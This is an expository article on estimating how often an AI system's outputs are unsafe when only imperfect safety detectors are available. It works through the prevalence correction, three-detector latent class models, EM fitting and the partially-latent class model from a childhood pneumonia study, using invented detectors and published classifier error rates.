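# Estimating how often an AI system's outputs are unsafe from several imperfect detectors

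## Why the share of flagged outputs is not the unsafe rate

The unsafe rate of an AI system is the share of its outputs that are truly unsafe within a fixed body of traffic, such as a month of conversations. Statisticians call this quantity prevalence and write it θ. People need it to decide whether to release a model or whether a new version is safer than the old one. The traffic can include millions of outputs, and human reviewers can read only a small fraction of them, so automatic detectors label every output as unsafe or safe. Each detector is wrong at its own rate, so an auditor has to correct for these errors when estimating θ from the flags, and report an interval that reflects the uncertainty.

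Epidemiologists have long had this problem with diagnostic tests, and most of the methods come from their work. The main one, the latent class model, assumes that every output has a true class nobody observes and treats the detectors as noisy measurements of it. The partially-latent class model, developed later from studies of childhood pneumonia, adds some cases whose true status the researchers know. Both are based on a simple equation that relates the share of outputs one detector flags to the unsafe rate.

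### What the detectors are and how often they err

OpenAI already runs audits on this scale routinely. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. GPT-5 Thinking models supplied all the labels, and the paper says these measurement procedures "may be imperfect". The rates are small. For example, a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking appeared in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000.

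Graders of this sort are language-model judges, which are general-purpose models instructed to assess an output. The other common kind of detector is the safety classifier, a model trained only for this task. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a typical one. It asks a small language model a yes/no question about a text, converts the model's relative weight on "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score passes 0.5. A lower threshold would catch more unsafe outputs but also raise more false alarms.

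Sensitivity and specificity describe such a detector. Sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags an unsafe output, and specificity is the probability that it does not flag a safe one. The false alarm rate, f, is one minus the specificity. The difference s − f is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect detector. If J is zero, the detector flags safe and unsafe outputs at the same rate, so its flags give no information about whether an output is safe.

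Recent measurements of detectors' sensitivity and false alarm rates vary widely. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 safety classifiers. On models' final responses, the best-balanced classifier, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.60% of the unsafe ones and flagged 14.76% of the safe ones, for a J of about 0.75. Most of the reference labels came from a majority vote of three language models, so they may contain errors too. For Meta's Llama Guard 4, the model card on NVIDIA's site gives a sensitivity of 69% and a false alarm rate of 11% on English text. In seven other languages, the averages are 43% and 3%.

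Some judges err mostly by flagging safe outputs, and others by missing unsafe ones. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 3.5 judge missed only 2 of the 177 outputs that humans labelled unsafe but flagged 112 of the 678 they labelled safe. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which used language models to judge compliance with human rights, the Grok, Gemini and Fanar judges mostly erred by missing violations. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives false alarm rates of only 0.01% to 0.02% on benign responses for its best probes, which are small classifiers that work from a language model's internal states. Some of the variation in false alarm rates must come from the test sets, since some benign text is harder to recognise as benign.

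### The flag-rate equation

In an invented example with three detectors, A, B and C, the true unsafe rate is 2%, so 100,000 outputs contain 2,000 unsafe ones and 98,000 safe ones. Detector A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, so it flags 90% of the unsafe outputs (1,800) and 3% of the safe ones (2,940). In total, it flags 4,740 outputs, or 4.74%, which is more than twice the true rate.

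The same count in symbols gives the flag rate μ, the share of outputs that a detector marks as unsafe:

μ = θs + (1 − θ)f

The first term is the share of outputs flagged correctly, and the second is the share flagged falsely. The equation is equivalent to μ = f + θ(s − f), so the flag rate is f when nothing is unsafe and rises by J = s − f for each unit of θ. For the three invented detectors, the equation gives the following.

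| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarm rate | Youden's J | Flag rate | Share of flags that are truly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 4.74% | 38% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 3.56% | 45% |
| C | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 2.38% | 59% |

All three overstate the unsafe rate, and so does their average of 3.56%. Detector C comes closest, although it has the lowest J. It raises 980 false alarms and misses 600 unsafe outputs, so it flags 380 more outputs than are unsafe, the smallest excess of the three.

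The last column gives the detector's precision, which vendors and researchers often quote. Precision in one audit is a poor guide to precision in the next because it depends on θ. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's precision on three pools of data. It averaged 0.955 across the two pools where most or all of the items were true targets, but was 0.183 in the third, where about one item in ten was a target. Sensitivity and the false alarm rate are each measured within one true class, so a change in the mix of safe and unsafe outputs does not by itself alter them.

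### Inverting it

If the auditor knows s and f, the equation has one unknown left, and solving for it gives

θ = (μ − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Machine-learning researchers also call it the adjusted count method, and *AuAu* (2026) uses it under that name to correct a judge's estimates of authoritarian leanings in language models. For detector A, it gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.02, the true rate.

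The size of the correction depends on θ. Missed outputs and false alarms cancel when θ equals f / (f + 1 − s), which is about 23% for detector A. The flag rate is too high below that point and too low above it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a detector with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, so the errors cancel near 25%. The correction therefore only moved its raw rate from 26.1% to 26.5%. The change can be much larger when θ is far below the point where the errors cancel. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), the model flagged 12.8% of UK police incident logs for evidence of substance misuse, and a simulation-based correction using human review lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

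An auditor who only needs to check whether the true unsafe rate is within a limit can use the equation to convert that limit into one on the detector's flag rate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does for a judge. For detector A, a limit of 1% unsafe outputs becomes a limit of 3.87% flagged outputs.

The formula also can't give a useful estimate when a detector flags nothing, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) found with a production judge whose flag rate on one batch was zero. Such a result could mean that the batch is clean or that the judge can't detect its defects. And if the flag rate falls below the assumed false alarm rate f, the formula returns a negative share, either by chance or because the value of f is wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero, which hides this warning sign.

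### An interval that counts all the uncertainty

In practice s and f are estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take them from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that carry both a human label and the judge's verdict, and carry their uncertainty through to the final figure. Their paper concerns the share of answers that are correct, but the algebra is the same for the share that are unsafe. With n outputs scanned by the detector, m₀ labelled safe outputs and m₁ labelled unsafe ones, the standard error of the corrected estimate is approximately

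√[ μ(1 − μ)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)

The first term under the root is the sampling error in the flag rate, which is close to zero once the detector has processed a million outputs. The other two come from estimating the false alarm rate and the sensitivity, and they shrink only with more labels. Dividing by J magnifies all three, especially for a weak detector, whose error rates are also noisier. For the 95% interval, Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data behind each error rate and shift the centre slightly, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

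In simulations with 1,000 outputs to judge and 200 labelled ones, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw rate almost never did. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, it contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but it was 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Correcting the scores makes them noisier. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores ranked six models correctly in 86% of random splits of the data, and the corrected scores in only 46%. When Lee and colleagues raised the labelled share of the data from 10% to 40%, the corrected scores ranked the models correctly in 75% of splits and the raw scores in 61%. Someone who only wants to rank models, and has few labels and a good judge, may be better off using the raw scores, but an auditor who needs the rate itself still has to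 correct them.

### Why specificity matters most when unsafe outputs are rare

Suppose the auditor of the invented system has a slightly wrong idea of detector A. The flag rate is 4.74% throughout.

| What the auditor believes about A | Corrected unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.97 (correct) | 2.0% |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.98 | 3.1% |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.96 | 0.9% |
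| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 | −0.3% |
| Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.97 | 2.3% |

When the unsafe rate is 2%, an error of one percentage point in the specificity moves the estimate by more than a point, while an error of ten points in the sensitivity moves it by only 0.3. This is because specificity applies to the 98,000 safe outputs, where one percentage point is 980 flags, while sensitivity applies to the 2,000 unsafe outputs, where one point is 20 flags. More generally, the derivatives that Lee and colleagues work out show that the estimate changes by (1 − θ)/J for each unit of error in the specificity and by θ/J for each unit in the sensitivity. The ratio between them is (1 − θ)/θ, or 49 to 1 when θ is 2%.

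The intervals follow the same pattern. Suppose detector A scans a million outputs, and its error rates on 500 labelled safe and 500 labelled unsafe outputs happen to match its true error rates. The formula of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% interval for the unsafe rate from almost zero to 3.5%. Raising the number of labelled unsafe outputs to 10,000 doesn't change the interval, but raising the number of labelled safe outputs to 10,000 instead narrows it to 1.6–2.4%.

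At the rates companies report, the demands on specificity are severe. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and compares the task to testing for a disease so rare that even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 47 outputs in 100,000 were unsafe, detector A would flag 3.04% of the traffic, against 3.00% if none were. An auditor cannot tell these cases apart without knowing the false alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, draws the same conclusion for a prevalence near one in a thousand. It therefore applies the correction only within a preselected group of reports, in which the condition is about a thousand times more common. This works well within the group, but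 cases outside it need a separate estimate.

### What an auditor may lack

The correction needs s and f, which often nobody has measured for the traffic in question. Published figures come from benchmarks. In TRACE, researchers chose the prompts for the benchmark and 45% of the final responses are unsafe, so the error rates may not hold for ordinary use. Many evaluations do not report the two rates. The main results in *Shieldstral* are F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity into a single number. Calculating the false alarm rate from an F1 score requires further information.

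The auditor could measure sensitivity and specificity afresh, but this requires many accurate labels. Sensitivity is hard to measure because unsafe outputs are rare, and a random sample of 1,000 outputs from the invented system would contain only about 20. Specificity also takes many labels because it must be measured precisely. The study of AI reviewers estimated its classifier's specificity at 0.968 from 94 negative cases with three errors, which is compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that estimates can drift to implausible values when labels are this scarce. They fit θ, s and f together and restrict s and f to ranges that the labelled data support, which reduced the mean squared error by up to roughly 9% against comparable methods. Reviewers also make mistakes.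 The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The auditor could instead label a random sample of the traffic, count the unsafe outputs and ignore the detector. Lee and colleagues give a condition under which the corrected estimate has a smaller variance than this plain count, and none of the three invented detectors meets it at an unsafe rate of 2%. For detector A, the corrected estimate has about twice the variance of a plain count that uses the same number of labels. A large stock of outputs already known to be safe would change that comparison, because the auditor could use it to estimate the false alarm rate precisely with little extra labeling.

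Without labels, each detector gives one flag rate but has two unknown error rates. Three detectors therefore give three equations in seven unknowns (the six error rates and the unsafe rate). More traffic makes the flag rates more precise but adds no equations.

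## How agreement among three detectors can reveal the unsafe rate without labels

Flag rates don't show how often the detectors flag the same output. In the invented system, A flags 4.74% of outputs and B flags 3.56%. If their flags were unrelated, both would flag about 169 outputs in every 100,000, but both flag 1,499. The overlap is larger because both detectors respond to whether an output is unsafe. The size of the excess depends on how many outputs are unsafe and how well each detector recognises them. With three detectors, the overlaps supply the four missing equations, provided the detectors' errors are unrelated.

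### The two-class latent class model

Three detectors can produce eight flag patterns, from all three flagging an output to none doing so. The latent class model treats the traffic as a mixture of unsafe and safe outputs and writes the probability of each pattern as a sum of two products. For outputs that A and B flag and C does not, it is

P(A and B only) = θ s_A s_B (1 − s_C) + (1 − θ) f_A f_B (1 − f_C)

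The first term covers unsafe outputs that A and B catch but C misses. The second covers safe outputs that A and B wrongly flag but C does not.

Multiplying the detectors' probabilities in this way requires conditional independence. Within each true class, the probability of any combination of verdicts must equal the product of the separate probabilities:

P(a, b, c | class) = P(a | class) × P(b | class) × P(c | class)

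The flags can still be strongly related across all traffic, as those of A and B are. The assumption rules out any further connection, such as a group of harmless medical questions that tends to set off all three detectors. These shared mistakes can bias the results badly. Because language models share training data and methods, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption for them, which leaves only a range for the answer.

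For the invented detectors, the eight equations give these counts per 100,000 outputs:

| Detectors that flag the output | Unsafe | Safe | Total | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1,008 | 1 | 1,009 | 99.9% |
| A and B only | 432 | 58 | 490 | 88% |
| A and C only | 252 | 29 | 281 | 90% |
| B and C only | 112 | 19 | 131 | 85% |
| A only | 108 | 2,852 | 2,960 | 3.6% |
| B only | 48 | 1,882 | 1,930 | 2.5% |
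| C only | 28 | 932 | 960 | 2.9% |
| None | 12 | 92,227 | 92,239 | 0.01% |

The auditor sees only the totals and has to work back to the other columns.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) applied a model of this kind to medical records, where several observers record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. In one example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits the model to yes/no verdicts from language-model judges and uses the remaining uncertainty about each item to predict where the evaluation is likely to be wrong.

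The model assumes that each output belongs to one of several distinct classes. *AGORA* (2026), which also concerns panels of judges, notes that this assumption fails when quality varies continuously. The fit then converges to the class model closest to the real distribution of ratings. Harm often varies continuously too, so the fitted "unsafe" class may not start at the threshold in the auditor's policy.

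### Counting equations and unknowns

With R detectors there are 2^R patterns. Their shares must sum to one, so 2^R − 1 of the shares are free to vary. The unknowns are the unsafe rate and two error rates for each detector, or 2R + 1 in total.

| Detectors | Free pattern frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

Two detectors are too few to determine the unsafe rate, however much traffic they scan. Suppose the auditor has only A and B. Their joint pattern of flags fits the true unsafe rate of 2%, but it fits a rate of 4% exactly as well if A and B have sensitivities of 0.62 and 0.59 and false alarm rates of 2.3% and 1.3%, respectively.

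*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that two tests can be enough if they are applied to two populations. Each population gives three free frequencies, for a total of six. If the tests' error rates are the same in both populations, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences. The prevalences must differ, because a test's positive rates in the two populations differ by (θ₁ − θ₂)J. If the prevalences are equal, this difference is zero and the second population adds no new equations.

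Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, on 555 people from a study in a US school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. Without data on who was ill, the method estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. These miss rates were close to those from another study, which gave both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. In that study, Mantoux missed 3.0% of cases and Tine 3.3%.

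*Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) proposes the same design for two classifiers and two unlabelled datasets. An auditor could try it on two parts of the traffic with different unsafe rates, such as coding requests and open-ended conversation. But the method would fail if a detector erred more often on one kind of text than on the other, which may well happen.

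### Solving for the unsafe rate

Three detectors on a single body of traffic have as many equations as unknowns, and the solution is short enough to do by hand. Let Y be 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one, and let X_A be 1 when A flags the output and 0 otherwise. Then

X_A − μ_A = J_A(Y − θ) + e_A

where e_A is A's random error, which averages zero within each class. Multiply this expression by the matching one for B and take the average over all outputs. Under conditional independence, every term that contains an error averages to zero. What remains is the covariance of the two detectors' flags:

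c_AB = θ(1 − θ) J_A J_B

This is the excess overlap from the start of the section: the share of outputs that both detectors flag, minus μ_A μ_B. The pairs A–C and B–C give two more equations of the same form. Multiplying all three deviations together and averaging gives the third central moment, T:

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) J_A J_B J_C

The auditor can calculate T from the observed patterns:

T = P(all three flag) − μ_A P(B and C flag) − μ_B P(A and C flag) − μ_C P(A and B flag) + 2μ_A μ_B μ_C.

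The three covariances alone cannot settle the unsafe rate, because many unsafe outputs and weak detectors can produce the same overlaps as few unsafe outputs and strong detectors. Adding T separates the two explanations. Write v for θ(1 − θ), square T and divide by the product of the covariances. All the J's cancel:

T² / (c_AB c_AC c_BC) = (1 − 2θ)² / v = 1/v − 4

In the invented system, c_AB = 0.01330, c_AC = 0.01177, c_BC = 0.01055 and T = 0.00881. The ratio T²/(c_AB · c_AC · c_BC) is 47.0, so v = 1/(47.0 + 4) = 0.0196. The equation θ(1 − θ) = 0.0196 has two solutions, 2% and 98%. Since T is positive and the detectors are better than chance, 1 − 2θ must be positive, so θ is 2%.

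For detector A, J_A is the square root of c_AB c_AC / (v c_BC), or 0.87. The flag-rate equation then gives a false alarm rate of μ_A − θJ_A = 0.0474 − 0.0174 = 0.03, and adding J_A gives a sensitivity of 0.90. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) derives this solution for three language-model judges. Equivalent formulas appeared earlier in *Tree cumulants and the geometry of binary tree models* (Zwiernik and Smith, 2010).

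If the assumptions hold, a large-sample approximation for the three invented detectors gives a 95% interval of about 1.9% to 2.1% from 100,000 unlabelled outputs. Detector A alone gave an interval from almost zero to 3.5%, even with a million outputs and 1,000 labels. The three-detector method relies on conditional independence instead of labels, so its narrow interval is only as trustworthy as that assumption.

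Small samples give less precise estimates. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) analysed the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three reported it in 34 men, and none did in 1,513. The moment formula gives a prevalence of 5.4% for these counts, which matches the paper's own estimate, but the paper reports a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 1% to 10%.

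### Why the two classes can swap names

We cannot tell from the pattern frequencies which class is unsafe. If we swap the names of the two classes, θ becomes 1 − θ, each detector's sensitivity swaps with its false alarm rate, and every equation still holds. The invented data therefore have a second solution that fits equally well, in which 98% of outputs are unsafe and detector A flags 3% of the unsafe outputs and 90% of the safe ones. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* that the equations for three independent classifiers have exactly these two solutions.

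Requiring J > 0 rules out the second story, in which every J is negative. An auditor can usually defend this requirement for a detector built to find unsafe outputs. Other researchers use weaker rules. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) requires only that more than half of the classifiers beat chance, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* picks the naming of the two classes that agrees better with the majority vote. A few outputs already known to be safe or unsafe would also show which story is right.

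### Fitting the model by expectation-maximisation

With real data, the closed formula can return impossible values, such as a negative false alarm rate, and it covers only three detectors. Most analysts instead look for the parameter values that make the observed patterns most probable, known as the maximum-likelihood estimates. Dawid and Skene found them with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which their abstract calls "slow but sure". It alternates between guessing the true classes and re-estimating the error rates:

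1. Choose starting values for θ and for every sensitivity and false alarm rate. Walter and Irwig took theirs from the majority vote, treating it as the truth.
2. For each flag pattern, use the current values to calculate w, the probability that an output with this pattern is unsafe. This is the expectation step.
3. Re-estimate everything, counting each output as w of an unsafe output and 1 − w of a safe one. The new θ is the average w. A detector's new sensitivity is the total w of the outputs it flagged, divided by the total w of all outputs, and its new false alarm rate is the same calculation with 1 − w. This is the maximisation step.
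4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Take an output that A and B flag and C does not. At the true parameter values, the unsafe term of its probability is 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.00432, and the safe term is 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.00058. Therefore

w = 0.00432 / (0.00432 + 0.00058) = 0.88

In the maximisation step, the output counts as 0.88 of an unsafe output that C missed and 0.12 of a safe one on which A and B raised false alarms. A majority vote would count it as wholly unsafe. An output that only A flags has a w of 0.036. A majority vote would count it as safe, but 2,960 of every 100,000 outputs are of this kind, and together they contribute 108 unsafe ones.

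On the invented data, treating the majority vote as the true label gives an unsafe rate of 1.91% and sensitivities of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.74 for the three detectors. These sensitivities are too high because each detector's own vote counts toward the majority it is compared with. Two rounds of EM lower them to 0.91, 0.82 and 0.71 and raise the unsafe rate to 1.94%, and further rounds move the estimates toward the true values.

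The likelihood never falls from one round to the next. However, as Jaffe and colleagues note, the algorithm guarantees only a local maximum, where the likelihood is higher than at nearby points but may be lower than at a more distant one. Analysts therefore usually run it from several starting points. They also need to check whether the safe and unsafe classes have been swapped, since starting with every J negative can lead to this mirror solution.

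### When a detector is weak or unsafe outputs are rare

Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a solution. *Blessing of dependence* (Gu, 2022) recounts that statisticians worked on this problem for decades before Allman, Matias and Rhodes proved in 2009 that latent class models can be generically identified, meaning that unlimited data would determine the parameters except at certain special values. With three detectors, the exceptions occur when any of the three covariances is zero, because the formula requires all of them to be nonzero. If detector C has a J of zero, its covariances with A and B are zero, and so is T. The auditor then has only two informative detectors and cannot find θ.

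A detector close to this point also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose C caught only 6% of unsafe outputs and still had a 1% false alarm rate, giving it a J of 0.05. The 95% interval from 100,000 outputs would widen to about 1.5–2.5%. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs, the auditor would need about 20 times as many outputs to recover the original precision.

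*Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, a worked example for the NTQR software package, shows how this can go wrong in practice. Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and GPT-4-Turbo judged whether 281 pieces of step-by-step arithmetic contained mistakes. The judges' errors were almost uncorrelated, but two of the three had a J near zero, at −0.05 and 0.09. The formula estimated that 77.6% of the pieces contained mistakes, but the true share was 84.3%. It also gave one judge an impossible accuracy of 103.6% on the correct pieces. Because one J was negative, neither of the formula's two solutions had every J above zero, so the example uses the known answers to choose between them.

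Rare unsafe outputs have a similar effect, because every covariance is proportional to θ(1 − θ). At the harassment rate that OpenAI estimated for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 47 in 100,000, the three invented detectors would agree in flagging only about 24 outputs in 100,000. The 95% interval for the unsafe rate would run from about 0.01% to 0.08%. A million outputs would narrow the interval to 0.04–0.06%, if conditional independence held closely enough at such low rates.

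### Why three detectors cannot test the model

Seven parameters can usually reproduce seven frequencies exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. If two detectors shared some of their mistakes, the estimates of θ and the error rates would normally change to account for the extra agreement, and the model would still match the frequency of every pattern.

The model rules out only some patterns of agreement. Zwiernik and Smith (2009), in *Implicit inequality constraints in a binary tree model*, show that the product of the three covariances cannot be negative, among other conditions. For example, if A agrees with both B and C more often than chance would produce, B and C cannot disagree with each other more often than chance would produce. When data violate these conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimates usually fall on the edge of the permitted range, such as a sensitivity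 of exactly 1. Such a value is a reason to suspect the model, although sampling error in a small dataset can also produce it.

With a fourth detector, the auditor has 15 frequencies to estimate nine unknowns and can use the remaining six to test the fit. Walter and Irwig caution that this test may have little power to detect correlated errors. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues suggest solving the model separately for each of the four possible trios and comparing the answers. Differences larger than sampling error are evidence against independence. If the answers agree, the errors may be independent, but Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues only conjecture that agreement guarantees this.

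## The partially-latent class model: adding outputs whose true status is known

The three-detector solution needs no labels, but it depends entirely on conditional independence, which three detectors are too few to test. An auditor who knows the true status of some outputs can use the partially-latent class model to include them in the analysis.

*Partially-Latent Class Models (pLCM) for Case-Control Studies of Childhood Pneumonia Etiology* (Wu, Deloria-Knoll and colleagues, 2014) developed the model for the Pneumonia Etiology Research for Child Health (PERCH) study, which investigated which microbes cause severe pneumonia in young children. With the same idea, an auditor can estimate the unsafe rate using only two detectors, provided they also have a set of outputs known to be safe.

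### Inferring a lung infection from swabs and blood

PERCH enrolled 4,232 children in hospital with severe pneumonia (the cases) and 5,119 children from the surrounding communities (the controls) in seven African and Asian countries, according to its final report, *Causes of severe pneumonia requiring hospital admission in children without HIV infection* (2019). The best evidence about a case would be fluid drawn from the infected lung with a needle. *The Etiology of Pneumonia From Analysis of Lung Aspirate and Pleural Fluid* reports that the study had ethical approval for this procedure in only four of the seven countries. Fewer than 1% of cases had a direct lung measurement, and Wu and colleagues warn that these cases did not represent the others.

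For nearly every child, the researchers had to rely on blood samples and swabs from the nose and throat. Healthy children carry many of the same microbes, so a positive swab can be unrelated to the pneumonia. In the final report, 98.9% of the cases and 98.0% of the controls had at least one pathogen in their swabs.

Wu and colleagues sort the measurements into three grades.

| Grade | Sensitivity | Specificity | Example in PERCH |
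|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Perfect | Perfect | Lung fluid |
| Silver | Imperfect | Perfect | Bacteria grown from blood |
| Bronze | Imperfect | Imperfect | Genetic (PCR) test of a swab |

The controls have no lung infection, so every positive swab from a control is a false alarm about the cause of pneumonia. Their results directly measure each bronze test's false alarm rate. Controls give no information about gold and silver tests, which have perfect specificity and so would always be negative for them.

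### The likelihood

The model assumes that exactly one pathogen from a fixed list causes each case. Let the list have K pathogens, and let π_k be the share of cases that pathogen k causes. The shares sum to one. Each pathogen has its own swab test, with sensitivity s_k and false alarm rate f_k, and x_k is 1 if that test is positive and 0 if it is negative. (In the paper's own notation, K is J, s is θ and f is ψ.)

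For a control, the probability of a set of swab results is

P(x | control) = ∏ₖ f_k^(x_k) (1 − f_k)^(1 − x_k)

Each positive test contributes its false alarm rate, and each negative test contributes one minus that rate. For a case whose cause is pathogen j, only test j behaves differently:

L_j(x) = s_j^(x_j) (1 − s_j)^(1 − x_j) × ∏_(k≠j) f_k^(x_k) (1 − f_k)^(1 − x_k)

Since nobody knows the cause, the probability for a case is the average over the possible causes:

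P(x | case) = π₁L₁(x) + π₂L₂(x) + … + π_K L_K(x)

If a lung sample shows that the cause is pathogen j, the sum reduces to the term π_j L_j(x). A blood culture result multiplies each L_j by the culture's sensitivity if it grew bacterium j, by one minus that sensitivity if it grew nothing, and by zero if it grew a different bacterium. The likelihood of the dataset is the product over all the children. The paper's displayed equation instead multiplies separate sums for swab, blood and lung, which would allow one child to have a different cause for each specimen. The sampling algorithm in its appendix keeps a single cause per child, as the formulas above do.

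These formulas require two assumptions. The first is conditional independence, as in the ordinary latent class model. The second is that a test for pathogen k is positive equally often in healthy children and in children whose pneumonia has a different cause. Wu and colleagues call this second assumption non-differential misclassification, and it lets them use the controls' false alarm rates for the cases.

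### Priors and the Gibbs sampler

Wu and colleagues fit the model by Bayesian methods, which start from a prior distribution for each unknown and update it with the data. The shares have a flat prior, under which every division of the cases among the pathogens is equally likely. The false alarm rates also have flat priors, because the control data give good estimates of them. For each sensitivity, experts name the lowest and highest plausible values, and the analyst chooses a distribution with 95% of its probability between them.

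In PERCH, the experts chose 50–100% for swab tests for viruses and 0–100% for those for bacteria. The range for blood culture, 5–15%, came from vaccine trials. A vaccine against one bacterium prevents many more cases of pneumonia than blood culture would have confirmed, and the ratio shows roughly what fraction of cases the culture misses.

A Gibbs sampler then draws from the updated distribution by repeating the following steps:

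1. For each case without a lung sample, calculate the probability of every possible cause from the current parameter values and draw one cause at random with these probabilities. Cases with a lung sample keep their known cause.
2. Draw a new false alarm rate for each swab test, based on how often it was positive among the controls and among the cases currently assigned to other causes.
3. Draw a new sensitivity for each test, based on how often it was positive among the cases currently assigned to its pathogen.
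4. Draw new shares, based on the number of cases assigned to each pathogen.

The expectation-maximisation algorithm does something similar, but it splits each case fractionally among the possible causes and ends with a single best estimate. The Gibbs sampler keeps moving among plausible values, and the spread of those values shows how uncertain the estimate is. Wu and colleagues ran the sampler as three separate chains, discarded the first 10,000 rounds of each and kept the next 50,000. The proportion of kept rounds in which a child is assigned to a given pathogen estimates the probability that it caused the child's illness.

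### What the controls leave undetermined

Among the cases, the share of positive results on swab test k is

π_k s_k + (1 − π_k) f_k

This is the flag-rate equation with π_k in place of the unsafe rate. The controls supply the false alarm rate f_k, so the data determine the excess over it, π_k(s_k − f_k). But the data can't distinguish a common pathogen with a weak test from a rare pathogen with a strong test.

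Overlaps between flags resolve this ambiguity when three detectors look for the same thing, but not here, because each test looks for a different pathogen. Under the model, the covariance of two swab tests among the cases equals minus the product of their two excesses, so it adds no information beyond the excesses. Larger combinations of tests add none either. The model has K sensitivities and K shares, which makes 2K − 1 unknowns because the shares sum to one. The K excesses give only K equations, which is K − 1 too few.

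Wu and colleagues get the same number, K − 1, by a different method. They show that K − 1 singular values are zero in the matrix of derivatives that relates the parameters to the probabilities of the observable results, so the parameters can change in K − 1 independent directions without changing those probabilities. The false alarm rates are identified, but the shares and sensitivities are only partially identified. Lung samples remove the problem by determining the shares. Without them, the missing information has to come from the prior ranges for the sensitivities, and some of the uncertainty in those ranges remains however many children the study enrols.

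The experts' range for a test's sensitivity can greatly affect the estimate, as it did for the virus parainfluenza type 1. The swab test found the virus in 5.6% of cases, 4.1 percentage points above its false alarm rate of about 1.5%. From these figures, the virus causes 4.2% of cases if the test's sensitivity is 99%, and 8.5% if it is 50%. The model estimated 6.4%. When Wu and colleagues replaced the experts' range with a flat prior from 0 to 100%, the estimate rose to 9.4% and its interval widened.

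A second kind of measurement can narrow the range. Deloria Knoll, Fu and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Estimation of Pneumonia Etiology*, illustrate this with hypothetical figures for pneumococcus, a common bacterium. Blood culture finds pneumococcus in 1.5% of cases. If the sensitivity of blood culture is 5% to 20%, pneumococcus causes 7.5% to 30% of cases. The swabs show an excess that would imply 15% of cases if the test were perfect, or 17% to 30% if its sensitivity is between 50% and 90%. Both measurements are therefore compatible with 17% to 30%. The full model combines the evidence this way for all the pathogens at once and also accounts for sampling error.

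### The simulation and the PERCH results

To see how much a few gold measurements add, Wu and colleagues simulated 500 cases and 500 controls. Pathogens A, B and C caused 67%, 26% and 7% of the cases. All three swab tests had a sensitivity of 0.9, but their false alarm rates were 0.60, 0.02 and 0.05. Either 1% of the cases (five children) or 10% (fifty) also had gold measurements.

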